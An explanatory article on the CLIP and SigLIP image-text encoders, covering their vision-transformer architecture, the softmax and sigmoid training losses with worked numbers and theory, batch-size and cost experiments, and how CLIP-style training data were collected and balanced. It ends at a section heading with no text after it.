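# CLIP and SigLIP: Image-Text Encoders as Shared Parts of Multimodal AI Systems

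## What CLIP and SigLIP are

CLIP and SigLIP are each a pair of neural networks that measure how well a piece of text matches an image. The image encoder turns the image into a list of numbers, and the text encoder turns the text into a list of the same length. A short calculation on the two lists gives the matching score. OpenAI published CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) in 2021. In 2023, Google DeepMind published SigLIP, which keeps the overall design but changes the training objective. It published a successor, SigLIP 2, in 2025.

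Before CLIP, most image recognition systems learned from photographs that people had sorted by hand into fixed categories. ImageNet, the best-known collection, took more than 25,000 workers to label 14 million images, according to OpenAI's *CLIP* announcement. A network trained on the usual 1,000 ImageNet categories can only assign an image to one of them. CLIP learned instead from 400 million images and the text that already accompanied them on the internet, so a user can test an image against any category that can be described in words. To separate dogs from cats, the user scores each photo against "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and takes the higher score. This is called zero-shot classification. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, reports 76.2% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet.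 That matches the original ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, although CLIP used none of the 1.28 million labelled ImageNet examples that ResNet-50 was trained on.

Other developers soon began to separate the two encoders and build them into larger systems, so each encoder's exact inputs and outputs matter.

### Vectors and cosine similarity

A vector is an ordered list of numbers, and an encoder is a network that maps an input to one or more vectors. The single vector that represents a whole image or a whole text is its embedding. In the smaller CLIP models discussed below, an embedding has 512 numbers, which need not mean anything to a person individually. Training aims to relate the embeddings to each other so that those of a photo and its caption point in similar directions.

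Cosine similarity measures how similar two directions are. For vectors x and y it is

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

where x · y is the dot product (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results) and ‖x‖ is the length of x. Both CLIP and SigLIP first scale every embedding to length one, after which the dot product alone gives the answer. Two vectors with the same direction score 1, two at right angles score 0, and two with opposite directions score −1.

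In practice, CLIP's cosines fall in a narrow part of that range. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) used CLIP to grade image captions in *CLIPScore* and never saw a negative cosine; the values generally ran from about 0 to 0.4. A cosine of 0.35 is therefore a high score and does not mean that a caption is "35% correct". The score is mostly useful for comparison with that of another caption or image.

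### Patches and the vision transformer

Radford and colleagues trained eight versions of CLIP. Five use ResNet image encoders, which slide small filters across the picture, and three use vision transformers. Vision transformers are the type that lasted. OpenAI found them about three times as efficient with computing power as ResNets, and SigLIP uses only vision transformers.

The transformer is a network design for text. It takes a sequence of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word, and passes them through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called self-attention updates every vector with information from the others, using weights that depend on the vectors' content. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the transformer to images with as few changes as possible. They cut each image into square patches and treated each patch as a word.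 Treating each pixel as a word would take far too much computation, because the computation in self-attention grows with the square of the sequence length.

An image H pixels high and W pixels wide divides into N = HW/P² patches of P by P pixels. Model names usually include the patch size. ViT-B/32 is a "Base" vision transformer with 32-pixel patches, and ViT-L/14 is a "Large" one with 14-pixel patches. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the first uses 49 patches and the second uses 256. Smaller patches, or a larger image at the same patch size, give the network finer detail but require more computation.

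Once the image is a sequence of patches, the network has no information about where each patch came from. Dosovitskiy and colleagues supply it by adding a position embedding, a learned vector for each place in the sequence. At the start of training, these vectors carry no information about the two-dimensional layout, so the network must learn from data which patches are neighbours.

### One photo and its caption

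Radford and colleagues illustrate their method with the caption "Pepper the aussie pup". Suppose a photo of Pepper goes through the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP. Preprocessing first resizes and crops the photo to 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. The image encoder then divides it into a 7 by 7 grid of patches. Each of the 49 patches holds 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, which a learned linear map reduces to 768.

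The encoder adds the position embeddings and puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. The class token corresponds to no part of the picture and starts out the same for every image. Over 12 layers of self-attention, it collects information from the patches. After the last layer, the encoder keeps the class token's 768 numbers, maps them linearly to 512, and scales the result to length one to produce the image embedding.

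The text encoder takes the caption as lower-case text, split into pieces from a vocabulary of about 49,000, with a marker at each end. Radford and colleagues capped the sequence at 76 pieces, so long captions do not fit. The text encoder is also a 12-layer transformer, but its self-attention lets each position draw only on itself and the positions before it. Only the end marker can draw on the entire caption, so the encoder takes its vector there, maps it linearly into the shared 512-number space, and scales it to length one.

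The dot product of the two embeddings is the similarity score for Pepper and her caption. Because the encoders exchange no information before this step, a search engine can embed a million photos once, store the vectors, and compare each new query with all of them with little computation.

To turn scores into probabilities, CLIP multiplies each cosine by a learned number, the temperature scale, and then compares the candidate texts with each other. A small difference in cosine similarity can become a large difference in probability. In an example from the usage notes in OpenAI's *CLIP* code repository, the picture is a diagram, and the candidate texts "a diagram", "a dog" and "a cat" get probabilities of 99.3%, 0.4% and 0.3%. The scale there is 100, so "a diagram" beat "a dog" by only about 0.055 in cosine similarity.

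SigLIP computes the cosine similarity the same way as CLIP. It then calculates a probability for each image-text pair separately, so the probabilities for several captions need not add up to one. In an example from Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, a photo gets a 19.8% probability of matching "2 cats", and that figure would stay the same whatever the other captions were.

### The three outputs that other systems take

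**The image embedding** is the vector that has just been followed to its score: one per image, in the same space as the text embeddings. Reducing many patch vectors to this one is called pooling, and CLIP and SigLIP do it differently. CLIP's vision transformers rely on the class token. SigLIP has a separate attention-pooling layer on top of the transformer. This layer holds a learned query, compares it with the final vector of every patch, turns the comparisons into weights, and returns a weighted combination of the patches. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), in *SigLIP 2*, describe the same kind of pooling for their text encoder. (CLIP's ResNet versions also pool by attention, with a query that depends on the average of the image.)

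**The patch features** are the vectors for the individual patches before pooling. They keep much of the information that an embedding loses, such as where something is in the picture. They are also much larger. *SigLIP-HD by Fine-to-Coarse Supervision* (Yang, Zhao and Zhao, 2026) presents an image encoder that can replace SigLIP 2's and returns 1,024 vectors of 1,152 numbers each for a single image.

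CLIP's patch features are outside the shared image-text space. They have 768 numbers in ViT-B/32 and 1,024 in ViT-L/14, while the embeddings have 512 and 768, so a raw patch feature has the wrong length for a dot product with a caption embedding. The last layer's patch outputs have a second problem. In that layer, the class token attends to the patch vectors from the previous layer, so the last layer's changes to the patches never affect the score, and training does not push them to be useful. It is therefore better to take CLIP's patch features from one layer earlier. SigLIP does not have this second problem because its attention pooling uses the final patch vectors directly.

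**The text encoder** produces two kinds of output. Search and zero-shot classification use the text embedding, a single vector for the whole caption. A system that needs more detail can use the full sequence of vectors, one for each piece of the caption. The documentation of AdapterHub, a library for adapting transformer models, shows how to get both from CLIP.

### Origins and releases

The idea of learning about images from the words near them is much older than CLIP. Radford and colleagues trace it to 1999, when Mori and colleagues trained a model to predict the nouns and adjectives in documents paired with images. In 2016 Joulin and colleagues trained convolutional networks, the family that includes ResNets, to predict words from the titles, descriptions and hashtags of online photos. Li and colleagues extended this to short phrases and tested their model on ImageNet without further training.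 It reached only 11.5% accuracy, but OpenAI calls this work the most inspirational for CLIP.

The step from predicting words to matching whole texts came from medicine, where hospitals have few labelled X-rays but many with a radiologist's report attached. *Contrastive Learning of Medical Visual Representations from Paired Images and Text* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) presented ConVIRT, which trains an image encoder and a text encoder to match each image to its report, and each report to its image, by cosine similarity. On four classification tasks, ConVIRT matched or outperformed a network pretrained on ImageNet with only a tenth as much labelled data.

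OpenAI's researchers first tried the older method, training a network to write out each image's caption word by word. It learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times more slowly than a simpler network that predicted which words occur in the caption, regardless of order. Replacing word prediction with matching made learning another four times faster. Radford and colleagues attribute this to the variety of text that people write next to pictures, which makes the exact words very hard to predict, while deciding which text belongs to which picture is easier. They describe CLIP as a simplified ConVIRT, but they trained it on far more data than the few hundred thousand pairs used for ConVIRT.

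Google had a similar model, ALIGN, at almost the same time. In *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained it on 1.8 billion images with barely filtered web text. It reached 76.4% on ImageNet, nearly the same as CLIP. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) introduced SigLIP, whose sigmoid loss needs less memory than CLIP's softmax loss. For SigLIP 2, Tschannen and colleagues added further training objectives but kept the architecture so that existing users could swap in the new weights and text tokenizer without changing the rest of their system.

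| Model | Developer and year | Training pairs | Weights | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConVIRT | Stanford, 2020 | 217,000 chest and 48,000 bone | Public | Chest images public; bone images from one hospital system |
| CLIP | OpenAI, 2021 | 400 million | Public | Private |
| ALIGN | Google, 2021 | 1.8 billion | Private | Private |
| SigLIP | Google DeepMind, 2023 | From WebLI, a Google web collection | Public | Private |
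| SigLIP 2 | Google DeepMind, 2025 | From WebLI (10 billion images, 12 billion texts) | Public, in four sizes | Private |

Anyone can download and run CLIP or SigLIP, but outsiders cannot inspect the images and captions used to train them. Other image-text datasets are public, including COYO-700M, RedCaps and Conceptual 12M, and other groups have trained models of the same kind on public data.

These models probably owe their influence more to the release of their weights than to any benchmark score. ALIGN was as accurate as CLIP, but far fewer people have built on it. Newer encoders continue to appear. *TIPSv2* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), for example, presents a family of general image-text encoders from Google DeepMind. SigLIP 2 remains competitive, however. In a ranking from *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), the nine best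 combinations of an image encoder and a small language model all use it.

Many kinds of systems reuse the encoders. Vision-language models, the chatbots that accept pictures, feed patch features to a language model. LLaVA-1.5, an openly available one, uses CLIP this way, but *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) also tests a recent Google model, Gemma 4 12B, that has no image encoder. Robot controllers use patch features to interpret camera images, and image generators use the text encoder to interpret a request. Search engines compare embeddings. For example, NVIDIA's *SigLIP 2 object search model* (2026) finds objects in warehouse or traffic images from a written description or another picture. Other systems use only the similarity score, either to filter badly captioned images out of training data or to grade captions automatically, as CLIPScore does. *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026)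 extends SigLIP 2 to video and sound.

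## How the softmax and sigmoid losses train the encoders

CLIP's two encoders start with random weights, so at first the cosine similarity between a photo and a caption doesn't indicate whether they match. Each training step embeds a batch of image-text pairs and computes a loss, a number that is high when the cosines of the true pairs are not clearly higher than those of the mismatched pairs. The step then changes every weight in both encoders slightly, in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats this a few hundred thousand times. CLIP and SigLIP differ in the formula they use to compute the loss from the cosines.

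### One step of CLIP training

A batch of N pairs gives N image embeddings x₁, …, x_N and N text embeddings y₁, …, y_N, all of length one. Their dot products fill a table with one row per image and one column per text. The N diagonal entries come from the true pairs, and the other N² − N come from negatives, which pair an image with another image's text. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each table had about 1.07 billion negatives.

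CLIP multiplies every cosine by the temperature scale t and applies the softmax function to each row. For image i, the probability of text j is

p(j | i) = exp(t xᵢ·yⱼ) / Σₖ exp(t xᵢ·yₖ)

The loss for the row is −ln p(i | i), known as the cross-entropy. It is 0 if the true text gets all the probability. If all texts get the same probability it is ln N, which is 10.4 for CLIP's batch. CLIP then does the same down each column, comparing the images for one text, and averages everything:

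L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ ln( exp(t xᵢ·yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(t xᵢ·yⱼ) ) + ln( exp(t xᵢ·yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(t xⱼ·yᵢ) ) ]

This is the softmax loss. Theoretical papers usually call it InfoNCE.

Radford and colleagues describe each training step as a new classification task with 32,768 classes and one example per class, for which the text encoder generates the classifier. Zero-shot classification is then the same task with fewer classes and class names written by the user.

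OpenAI chose this objective because it learned about twelve times faster than captioning. Ignoring word order made learning three times faster, and matching images with texts instead of predicting words made it another four times faster. The factor of four is the cleaner result because only the objective changed. The captioning model's 63-million-parameter transformer also used twice as much computation as its ResNet-50 image encoder. Both speedups were measured by zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet within the first 400 million images of training. They do not show that captioning is useless, and SigLIP 2 later added a captioning loss.

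### A batch of three

Suppose a batch has three pairs, and one image has a cosine of 0.30 with its own text and 0.20 and 0.15 with the other two. CLIP multiplies these cosines by a temperature scale that starts at 1/0.07, or about 14.3, which gives 4.29, 2.86 and 2.14. The softmax then gives the true text a probability of 0.737, so the loss for this row is −ln 0.737 = 0.305. The true text already ranks first, but the loss can still fall if the gaps between its cosine and the other two grow.

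The loss can also fall if t grows. The last column of the table shows the risk of increasing t for an image whose own text has a cosine of 0.20 while a wrong text has 0.30.

| Temperature scale | Probability of the true text | Loss | Loss if the 0.30 belonged to a wrong text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.3 | 0.737 | 0.305 | 1.73 |
| 100 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 10.0 |

With a high scale, the loss is close to zero when the correct text ranks first and large when a wrong text does. A high scale also concentrates training on the wrong texts most similar to the image, because the loss pushes each wrong text's cosine down in proportion to that text's probability. At a scale of 14.3, the push on a wrong text with a cosine of 0.20 is twice as strong as the push on one with a cosine of 0.15. At a scale of 100, it is 148 times as strong.

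Without a scale, the softmax loss would hardly work, because cosines cannot exceed 1. With t = 1 and a batch of 32,768, the true text would get a probability of only 0.02% even if its cosine were 1 and every other cosine were −1. Radford and colleagues had to cap the learned scale at 100 to keep training stable. The released model's usage example uses a scale of 100, which suggests that training reached the cap.

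### The sigmoid loss

Zhai and colleagues replaced the comparison within rows and columns with a separate yes-or-no question for every entry of the table. With σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), the sigmoid function, the loss for image i and text j is

Lᵢⱼ = −ln σ( zᵢⱼ (t xᵢ·yⱼ + b) )

where zᵢⱼ is 1 for a true pair and −1 for a negative. The total is the sum over all N² entries, divided by N. The new number b is a bias, which the model learns together with t.

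This version comes from the pseudocode in the SigLIP paper. The paper's equation gives b the opposite sign, which does not fit its starting value of −10. Later papers follow the pseudocode, including *BiCLIP* (Mantini and Shah, 2026), which adapts both CLIP and SigLIP to specialised image collections.

The loss includes a bias b because negatives vastly outnumber true pairs. At the start of training, with t = 10, an image in a batch of 32,768 might have a cosine of 0.2 with every text. Without b, each negative would add ln(1 + e²) = 2.13 to the loss, so the 32,767 negatives would add about 70,000, while the true pair would add 0.13. The first training steps would mostly push all images away from all texts. With b = −10, each negative adds only ln(1 + e⁻⁸) = 0.000335, so together they add about 11, which is similar to the 8 from the true pair. On its own, a bias of −10 corresponds to a probability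 of about 1 in 22,000 that a combination is a true pair, close to the real rate of 1 in 32,768.

In practice, starting the bias at −10 improves accuracy modestly. Zhai and colleagues trained small models on 900 million examples with a batch size of 8,000. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 63.0% with the bias starting at −10, 62.0% without any bias, and 61.7% with the bias starting at 0. Accuracy dropped to 53.7% when both t and b started at poor values (t = 1 and b = 0).

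Training changes both values a lot. *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2025) reports t ≈ 117.8 and b ≈ −12.9 for a trained Base-size model. With these values, the probability passes 50% at a cosine of 12.9/117.8, or 0.11. (The paper's formula uses the opposite sign for b, which puts this point at −0.11.) The probability rises steeply, from 0.1% at a cosine of 0.05 to 99.7% at 0.16.

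### The score that each loss aims for

If the training data were unlimited and the encoders could assign any score to any pair, the score that minimises each loss would follow from Bayes' rule.

For a given image x, the batch contains one text from p(y | x), the captions that people write for that image, and N − 1 texts from p(y), captions in general. Let r(x, y) = p(y | x)/p(y), which is how many times more likely the text is with this image than without it. The probability that text j is the true one is

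r(x, yⱼ) / Σₖ r(x, yₖ)

Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the real ones. The softmax has the same form as the real probabilities, with exp(t x·y) in place of r(x, y), so the two are equal if t x·y equals ln r(x, y) plus a constant. The rows alone would allow a different constant for each image, and the columns alone a different one for each text, so satisfying both requires a single constant for the whole table.

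The quantity ln r is the pointwise mutual information of the image and the text. Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues build on this result in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (2024). They also show that if a model reaches this optimum, a linear classifier on its image embeddings can come close to the best possible classifier, provided that the texts describing a class contain little information about any particular image. A template such as "a photo of a dog" roughly meets that condition.

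Pointwise mutual information favours specific captions. Suppose "a dog" makes up 1 in 1,000 of all captions and 1 in 10 of the captions people would give a photo of Pepper. Then r is 100 and the score is 4.6. If "Pepper the aussie pup" makes up 1 in a billion of all captions and 1 in 1,000 of the captions for this photo, r is a million and the score is 13.8. The specific caption scores higher even though people would write the general one a hundred times as often.

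For the sigmoid loss, each text is a question of its own. A given text either is the one true text or is among the N − 1 others, so the probability that it is the true one is r/(r + N − 1). Taking the log-odds gives

t x·y + b = ln r(x, y) − ln(N − 1)

as Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues (2025) derive in *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator*. So the sigmoid loss also aims for pointwise mutual information, but its constant is fixed at −ln(N − 1), about −10.4 for a batch of 32,768.

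This helps explain why SigLIP's probabilities often look low. Even an ideal model would give 50% only to a caption that is 32,767 times more likely with the image than without it. In the Hugging Face example, the photo matched "2 cats" with a probability of 19.8%, which on this reading means the caption is about 8,000 times more likely with the photo than without it. The percentage is the chance of picking out the true caption from a set the size of the training batch, and it is a poor measure of whether the caption is correct.

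The average of ln r over all true pairs is the mutual information between images and texts, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) presents CLIP's training as a way to raise a lower bound on this quantity, since the mutual information of the embeddings is at least ln N − L. With CLIP's batch size, the bound cannot exceed 10.4, however good the model is. The bound also does not fully explain why the embeddings are useful, since Uesaka and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which tighter bounds led to worse representations.

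Some evidence suggests that real models approximate the ideal score. If CLIP's scores behave like ln r, a caption with no information about its picture should score about the same with every picture. Uchiyama and colleagues used CLIP to measure how far each caption in the MSCOCO dataset departs from such uniform scores. Remarks by annotators whose image had failed to load, such as "There is no image here to provide a caption for", were among the lowest, with values around 2. Captions about a bottle of beer next to a keyboard had values around 35.

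They also trained very small encoders on artificial data for which the true ratios are known. The softmax loss recovered these ratios almost perfectly in all ten settings. The sigmoid loss gave erratic results. With 16 classes, the correlation with the true ratios was 0.999 in 512 dimensions but 0.36 in 64. A wrong constant cannot explain this, because a constant does not affect correlation. Whether full-size SigLIP models have the same weakness is an open question, and a toy experiment with three-layer networks is weak evidence that they do.

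### Finite embeddings and false negatives

Uesaka and colleagues conclude that no embedding of practical size can reach the optimum exactly, because it would have to reproduce the full table of true values of ln r. If N images and N texts have embeddings of d numbers, their table of dot products has a rank of at most d, meaning that every row is a weighted sum of the same d rows. Adding a constant raises the limit to d + 1, but the table of ln r may have a much higher rank.

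This limit seems to matter little in practice. Uesaka and colleagues gave each image and text a weighted set of vectors instead of one, and compared the sets with a nonlinear function that is not subject to the rank limit. After training on 12 million pairs, the average accuracy of linear classifiers on 13 datasets rose from 77.9% to 79.1%. On a smaller training set, a version that kept the ordinary dot product did just as well in zero-shot classification (27.3% against 27.0%), so the nonlinear function did not help there.

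The second departure from the ideal is in the data. Both losses treat a text as wrong for every image but its own, an assumption that Zhai and colleagues call "noisy and imperfect". If a batch contains two photos of poodles, the caption of one may also describe the other, which makes that combination a false negative. If 1 in 10,000 pairs share a caption, a batch of 32,768 that contains one such pair will contain about three more, and the loss will push each copy of the caption away from the other copies' images, even though it fits them.

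The formula for the optimum already accounts for false negatives, because the N − 1 other texts in the derivation include captions that happen to fit the image. These matches limit the ratio r to at most 1/p(y), so a caption that makes up 1% of the data has a ratio of at most 100. An ideal SigLIP model would then give that caption a probability of no more than 0.3%, even for an image it describes exactly. A caption can therefore score low because it is common, and a single cut-off for all captions will remove generic ones first.

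Training data also contain the opposite error, pairs treated as matches even though the text has nothing to do with the image. To test the effect of such pairs, Zhai and colleagues replaced some images with random noise, replaced some texts with random tokens, and shuffled part of each batch. Models trained with the sigmoid loss kept their lead over softmax models as the corruption increased.

### Embeddings that bring the loss to zero

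A separate line of theory concerns which arrangement of the embeddings gives the lowest loss for a fixed set of N pairs. It assumes that each text fits only its own image and that the encoders can place the embeddings anywhere.

In *Analysis of Using Sigmoid Loss for Contrastive Learning*, Lee, Chang and Sohn (2024) worked out which arrangement of embeddings minimizes the sigmoid loss when the embeddings have at least as many dimensions as there are pairs. They held the scale t fixed and set the bias b to −t in the notation used here, which is how SigLIP starts (t = 10, b = −10). If t is above roughly ln N, where N is the number of pairs, the best arrangement is a regular simplex, in which each image coincides with its text and different pairs are equally far apart, with a cosine of −1/(N − 1). If t is below about half of ln N, the best arrangement is useless. All images sit at one point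 and all texts at the opposite point, because separating every mismatched pair lowers the loss more than separating the true pairs raises it. For 32,768 pairs, the two limits are 10.4 and 4.9. SigLIP's t starts just below the upper limit and rises far above it during training.

*Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* (2026) proves a similar result for data sorted into K classes of unequal size, using a version of the loss that gives each class equal weight. When this loss is at its minimum, every class shrinks to a single point and the points form a simplex. Each class has its own bias, but all the biases are equal at the minimum, which supports SigLIP's use of a single bias. The proof requires at least K − 1 dimensions.

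Requirements of this kind exclude the real models, which fit about ten billion pairs into about a thousand dimensions. Bangachev and colleagues removed the restriction and let t and b change during training, as SigLIP does. They found that the sigmoid loss can approach zero exactly when a single threshold β separates the cosines, with some margin m:

xᵢ·yᵢ ≥ β + m for every true pair

xᵢ·yⱼ ≤ β − m for every negative

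With such an arrangement, the loss shrinks roughly like e^(−tm) as t grows with b = −βt. An image's embedding does not have to be close to its text's embedding. This allows the modality gap, the separation of image and text embeddings into two regions, and also lets one encoder stay fixed while the other learns to match it. With the softmax loss in one direction, each image may have its own threshold, so a threshold that is right for one image may be wrong for another. The sigmoid loss instead pushes all images towards the same threshold.

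Scores grow without limit in this theory but settle at a finite value in the earlier derivation, because the two rest on different assumptions. The loss can go to zero only if no text fits two images. Captions on the web overlap, so the loss cannot reach zero there, and pointwise mutual information is the better guide to what a score means.

Bangachev and colleagues measured eight SigLIP models on ImageNet. In the smallest model at 224 pixels, true pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.095 and negatives averaged −0.031. The two groups overlap. A threshold separated them, with a margin of 0.010, only after the researchers excluded the lowest 5% of true pairs and the highest 5% of negatives. They regard this as nearly meeting the condition, which is generous because 5% of ImageNet's 1,000 class names is 50 names.

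The number of dimensions is probably not what keeps the margin so small. By their lower bound on how many pairs fit, which is exact only for very long embeddings, ten billion pairs in 768 dimensions could have a margin of around 0.23. This is compatible with the rank argument of Uesaka and colleagues, because putting every true pair above every negative takes few dimensions, even though reproducing every value of ln r takes a great many. But the bound is for unrelated points that can go anywhere, while a real encoder gives similar images similar embeddings, which it must do to work on images it has never seen.

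The bias adds little to what the embeddings can express. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) proves that one extra dimension can always replace it, though this divides the margin by 1 + |β|. With a threshold of 0.11, the margin shrinks by about 10%. The bias is therefore useful for its effect on training, which fits the one-point gain that Zhai and colleagues measured. For the softmax loss, *Multi-modal contrastive learning adapts to intrinsic dimensions of shared latent variables* (2025) proves that the best encoders use only as many dimensions as the images and texts have in common, even when the embedding has more.

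### Computing the loss in chunks

The sigmoid loss has a practical advantage because it can be computed separately for each entry of the table. A softmax probability depends on the sum of its whole row or column, so the processors that share a batch must exchange all their embeddings before any of them can finish. Keeping the softmax numerically stable normally requires another pass to find the largest value.

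Zhai and colleagues explain their alternative using an example with three processors and a batch of 12 image-text pairs. Each processor holds four images and their four texts, and computes the 4 by 4 block of the table for them. It adds up the losses in the block, keeps the total, and passes its texts to its neighbour. It then does the same for its original images and the four texts it has received. After three rounds, every image has been compared with every text, and the three processors' totals add up to the loss for the full batch.

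Each processor holds only one block at a time. With 32,768 pairs on 32 chips, a block has about a million entries, and the full table has about a thousand times as many. OpenAI also divided the table among its processors, but the softmax sums still ran over the whole batch. On four of Google's TPUv4 chips, a Base-size SigLIP could train with a batch of 4,096, compared with 2,048 for the matching softmax model.

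### How large a batch needs to be

Larger batches supply more negatives, which make the task harder, and researchers had long assumed that larger batches were better. Most studies had stopped at a batch size of about 64,000. The sigmoid loss uses little memory, so Zhai and colleagues could train with much larger batches.

The most extreme test in "Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training" varied the batch size from 512 to one million pairs, with 18 billion examples in every run. It kept a pretrained image encoder locked, so only the text encoder learned and the image embeddings could be computed once in advance. The sigmoid loss did much better with batches below 16,000, but the softmax loss caught up as batches grew. Accuracy levelled off at about 32,000, rose slightly to a peak at 256,000, and did not improve further at one million.

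When both encoders were trained from scratch on nine billion examples, SigLIP did best with a batch size of 32,000. The softmax loss did best at 98,000, but its result was still slightly lower. Both did worse at 307,000, perhaps partly because a larger batch leaves fewer training steps for the same amount of data, in this case about 29,000 instead of the 275,000 at a batch size of 32,000. Zhai and colleagues saw this effect in the locked setting, where a batch size of 262,000 clearly beat 8,000 only if training went on long enough. Large batches also made training unstable, with sudden spikes in the size of the updates. Lowering the optimiser setting β₂ from 0.999 to 0.95, which reduces the influence of older gradients, was enough to control the spikes.

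In a multilingual version, average retrieval accuracy over 36 languages fell from 34.9% with a batch of 32,000 to 32.7% with 240,000, and for Chinese it fell from 32.5% to 23.7%. The team had expected large batches to help, since each would contain more wrong captions in the same language as the right one.

A further experiment showed that most negatives contribute little. A batch of 16,000 has about 268 million negatives, and the researchers kept only a chosen share of them. Keeping only the easiest made training fail, and removing negatives at random made the model worse, but keeping only the hardest almost preserved its quality. It is difficult to find the hardest negatives with little computation, because the program has to compute the scores before it can identify them.

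These experiments isolate the effect of the loss, unlike comparisons between the released models. At the same size and resolution, the released SigLIP scores 76.2% on ImageNet and CLIP scores 68.3%, but SigLIP trained on a different dataset and saw 40 billion examples, about three times as many as CLIP. In the controlled comparison, the best sigmoid model was only slightly better than the best softmax model, so the different data and longer training probably account for most of the eight-point gap. The main contribution of the sigmoid loss was to make good training possible with smaller batches and less memory.

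### What training costs

Radford and colleagues trained each CLIP model for 32 passes over the 400 million pairs. The largest ResNet took 18 days on 592 V100 GPUs, or about 10,700 GPU-days. The largest vision transformer, ViT-L/14, took 12 days on 256 V100 GPUs, or about 3,100 GPU-days. It became the best CLIP model after one more pass at a higher image resolution.

Zhai and colleagues trained a Base-size SigLIP from scratch to 72.1% accuracy on ImageNet in two days on 32 TPUv4 chips (64 chip-days), and to 73.4% in five days. For comparison, they cite an estimate of about 2,500 chip-days on the older TPUv3 for a CLIP model with 72.6% accuracy. The loss cannot explain all of this reduction, since the chips, the data and the length of the texts also differ.

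Training takes the least compute when it reuses a pretrained image encoder. With a large pretrained image encoder locked, four chips took less than two days to train a text encoder, and the pair reached 84.5% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. Tschannen and colleagues used far more compute for SigLIP 2. They kept the sigmoid loss and the batch size of 32,000, but added several losses and trained on 40 billion examples with up to 2,048 TPUv5e chips.

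## Where the image-caption pairs come from

Most captions in these training sets are alt-text, the description that a web page stores with an image for screen readers and search engines. Much of it is useless for training. *DINOv2 Meets Text* (2024), which adds a text encoder to an existing image-only model, gives examples from its own data, such as "click to enlarge", "Certified pre-owned 2018" and template code where a product name should be. The web holds tens of billions of image-text pairs, so developers have to choose among them. In controlled tests, this choice affects accuracy far more than switching from a softmax to a sigmoid loss.

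### CLIP's 400 million pairs

The datasets available in 2021 were too small for OpenAI's purposes. Two carefully labelled datasets had about 100,000 training photos each. A third, YFCC100M, had 100 million photos, but many of the titles were camera file names. Radford and colleagues kept only the photos with a title or description in natural English, which left 15 million.

They therefore collected a new set in three steps:

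1. They drew up a list of 500,000 queries. It began with every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia. They added pairs of words that appear together unusually often, the titles of frequently searched Wikipedia articles, and any missing entries from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning.
2. They looked for image-text pairs whose text contained one of the queries.
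3. They kept up to 20,000 pairs per query, so that common subjects would not crowd out rare ones.

The result was 400 million pairs. The cap would have allowed up to 10 billion, so most queries must have fallen well short of it. OpenAI has never released the pairs and describes their origin only as "a variety of publicly available sources on the Internet".

### MetaCLIP's reconstruction

In *Demystifying CLIP Data* (2023), Xu, Xie and colleagues at Meta tried to rebuild the set from this short description. They compiled their own list of 500,000 entries, guessing the thresholds OpenAI had left out, and searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. About half of the English pairs contained an entry, which gave them a pool of 1.6 billion pairs.

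The matches were very uneven. About 114,000 entries had none, while 16,000 entries accounted for about 95% of the total. The word "photo" alone had 54 million matches. To even this out, the program selects each entry in a caption with a probability of 20,000 divided by the entry's total number of matches, or 1 if it has fewer than 20,000. It keeps the pair if it selects at least one entry. A caption whose only match is "photo" has about a 1 in 2,700 chance of being kept, but one that also names a rare orchid is always kept. The procedure therefore favours detailed captions as well as rare subjects.

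Xu and colleagues then compared datasets using a ViT-B/32 model and 12.8 billion training examples, counting repeats.

| Training data | Pairs | Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, all languages | 1.1 billion | 54.1% |
| Common Crawl, English | 400 million | 57.4% |
| English, caption contains an entry | 400 million | 60.8% |
| The same, balanced (MetaCLIP) | 400 million | 65.5% |
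| OpenAI's dataset | 400 million | 63.4% |
| LAION-400M, a public dataset | 407 million | 60.0% |

Balancing added almost five points. More data did not make up for a lack of balancing, since a model trained on the entire pool of 1.6 billion matched pairs reached only 61.9%. The smaller gap between MetaCLIP and OpenAI's dataset is less certain. Another model of the same size trained on LAION-400M scored 62.9% in the same paper, so training details can apparently change the result by a few points.

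The reconstruction also has different strengths from the original. With the larger ViT-L/14, it raised accuracy on bird species from 63.3% to 75.9% but lowered accuracy on handwritten digits from 76.4% to 61.7%.

Xu and colleagues present their method as free of "blackbox" filters, which is true of the matching and balancing, but their full pipeline also discards images that an internal Meta classifier flags as inappropriate. *DINOv2 Meets Text* argues that balancing the captions does not reliably balance the images, because many captions describe their images poorly. It therefore also groups the images by appearance and samples from those groups.

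### Filtering with CLIP itself

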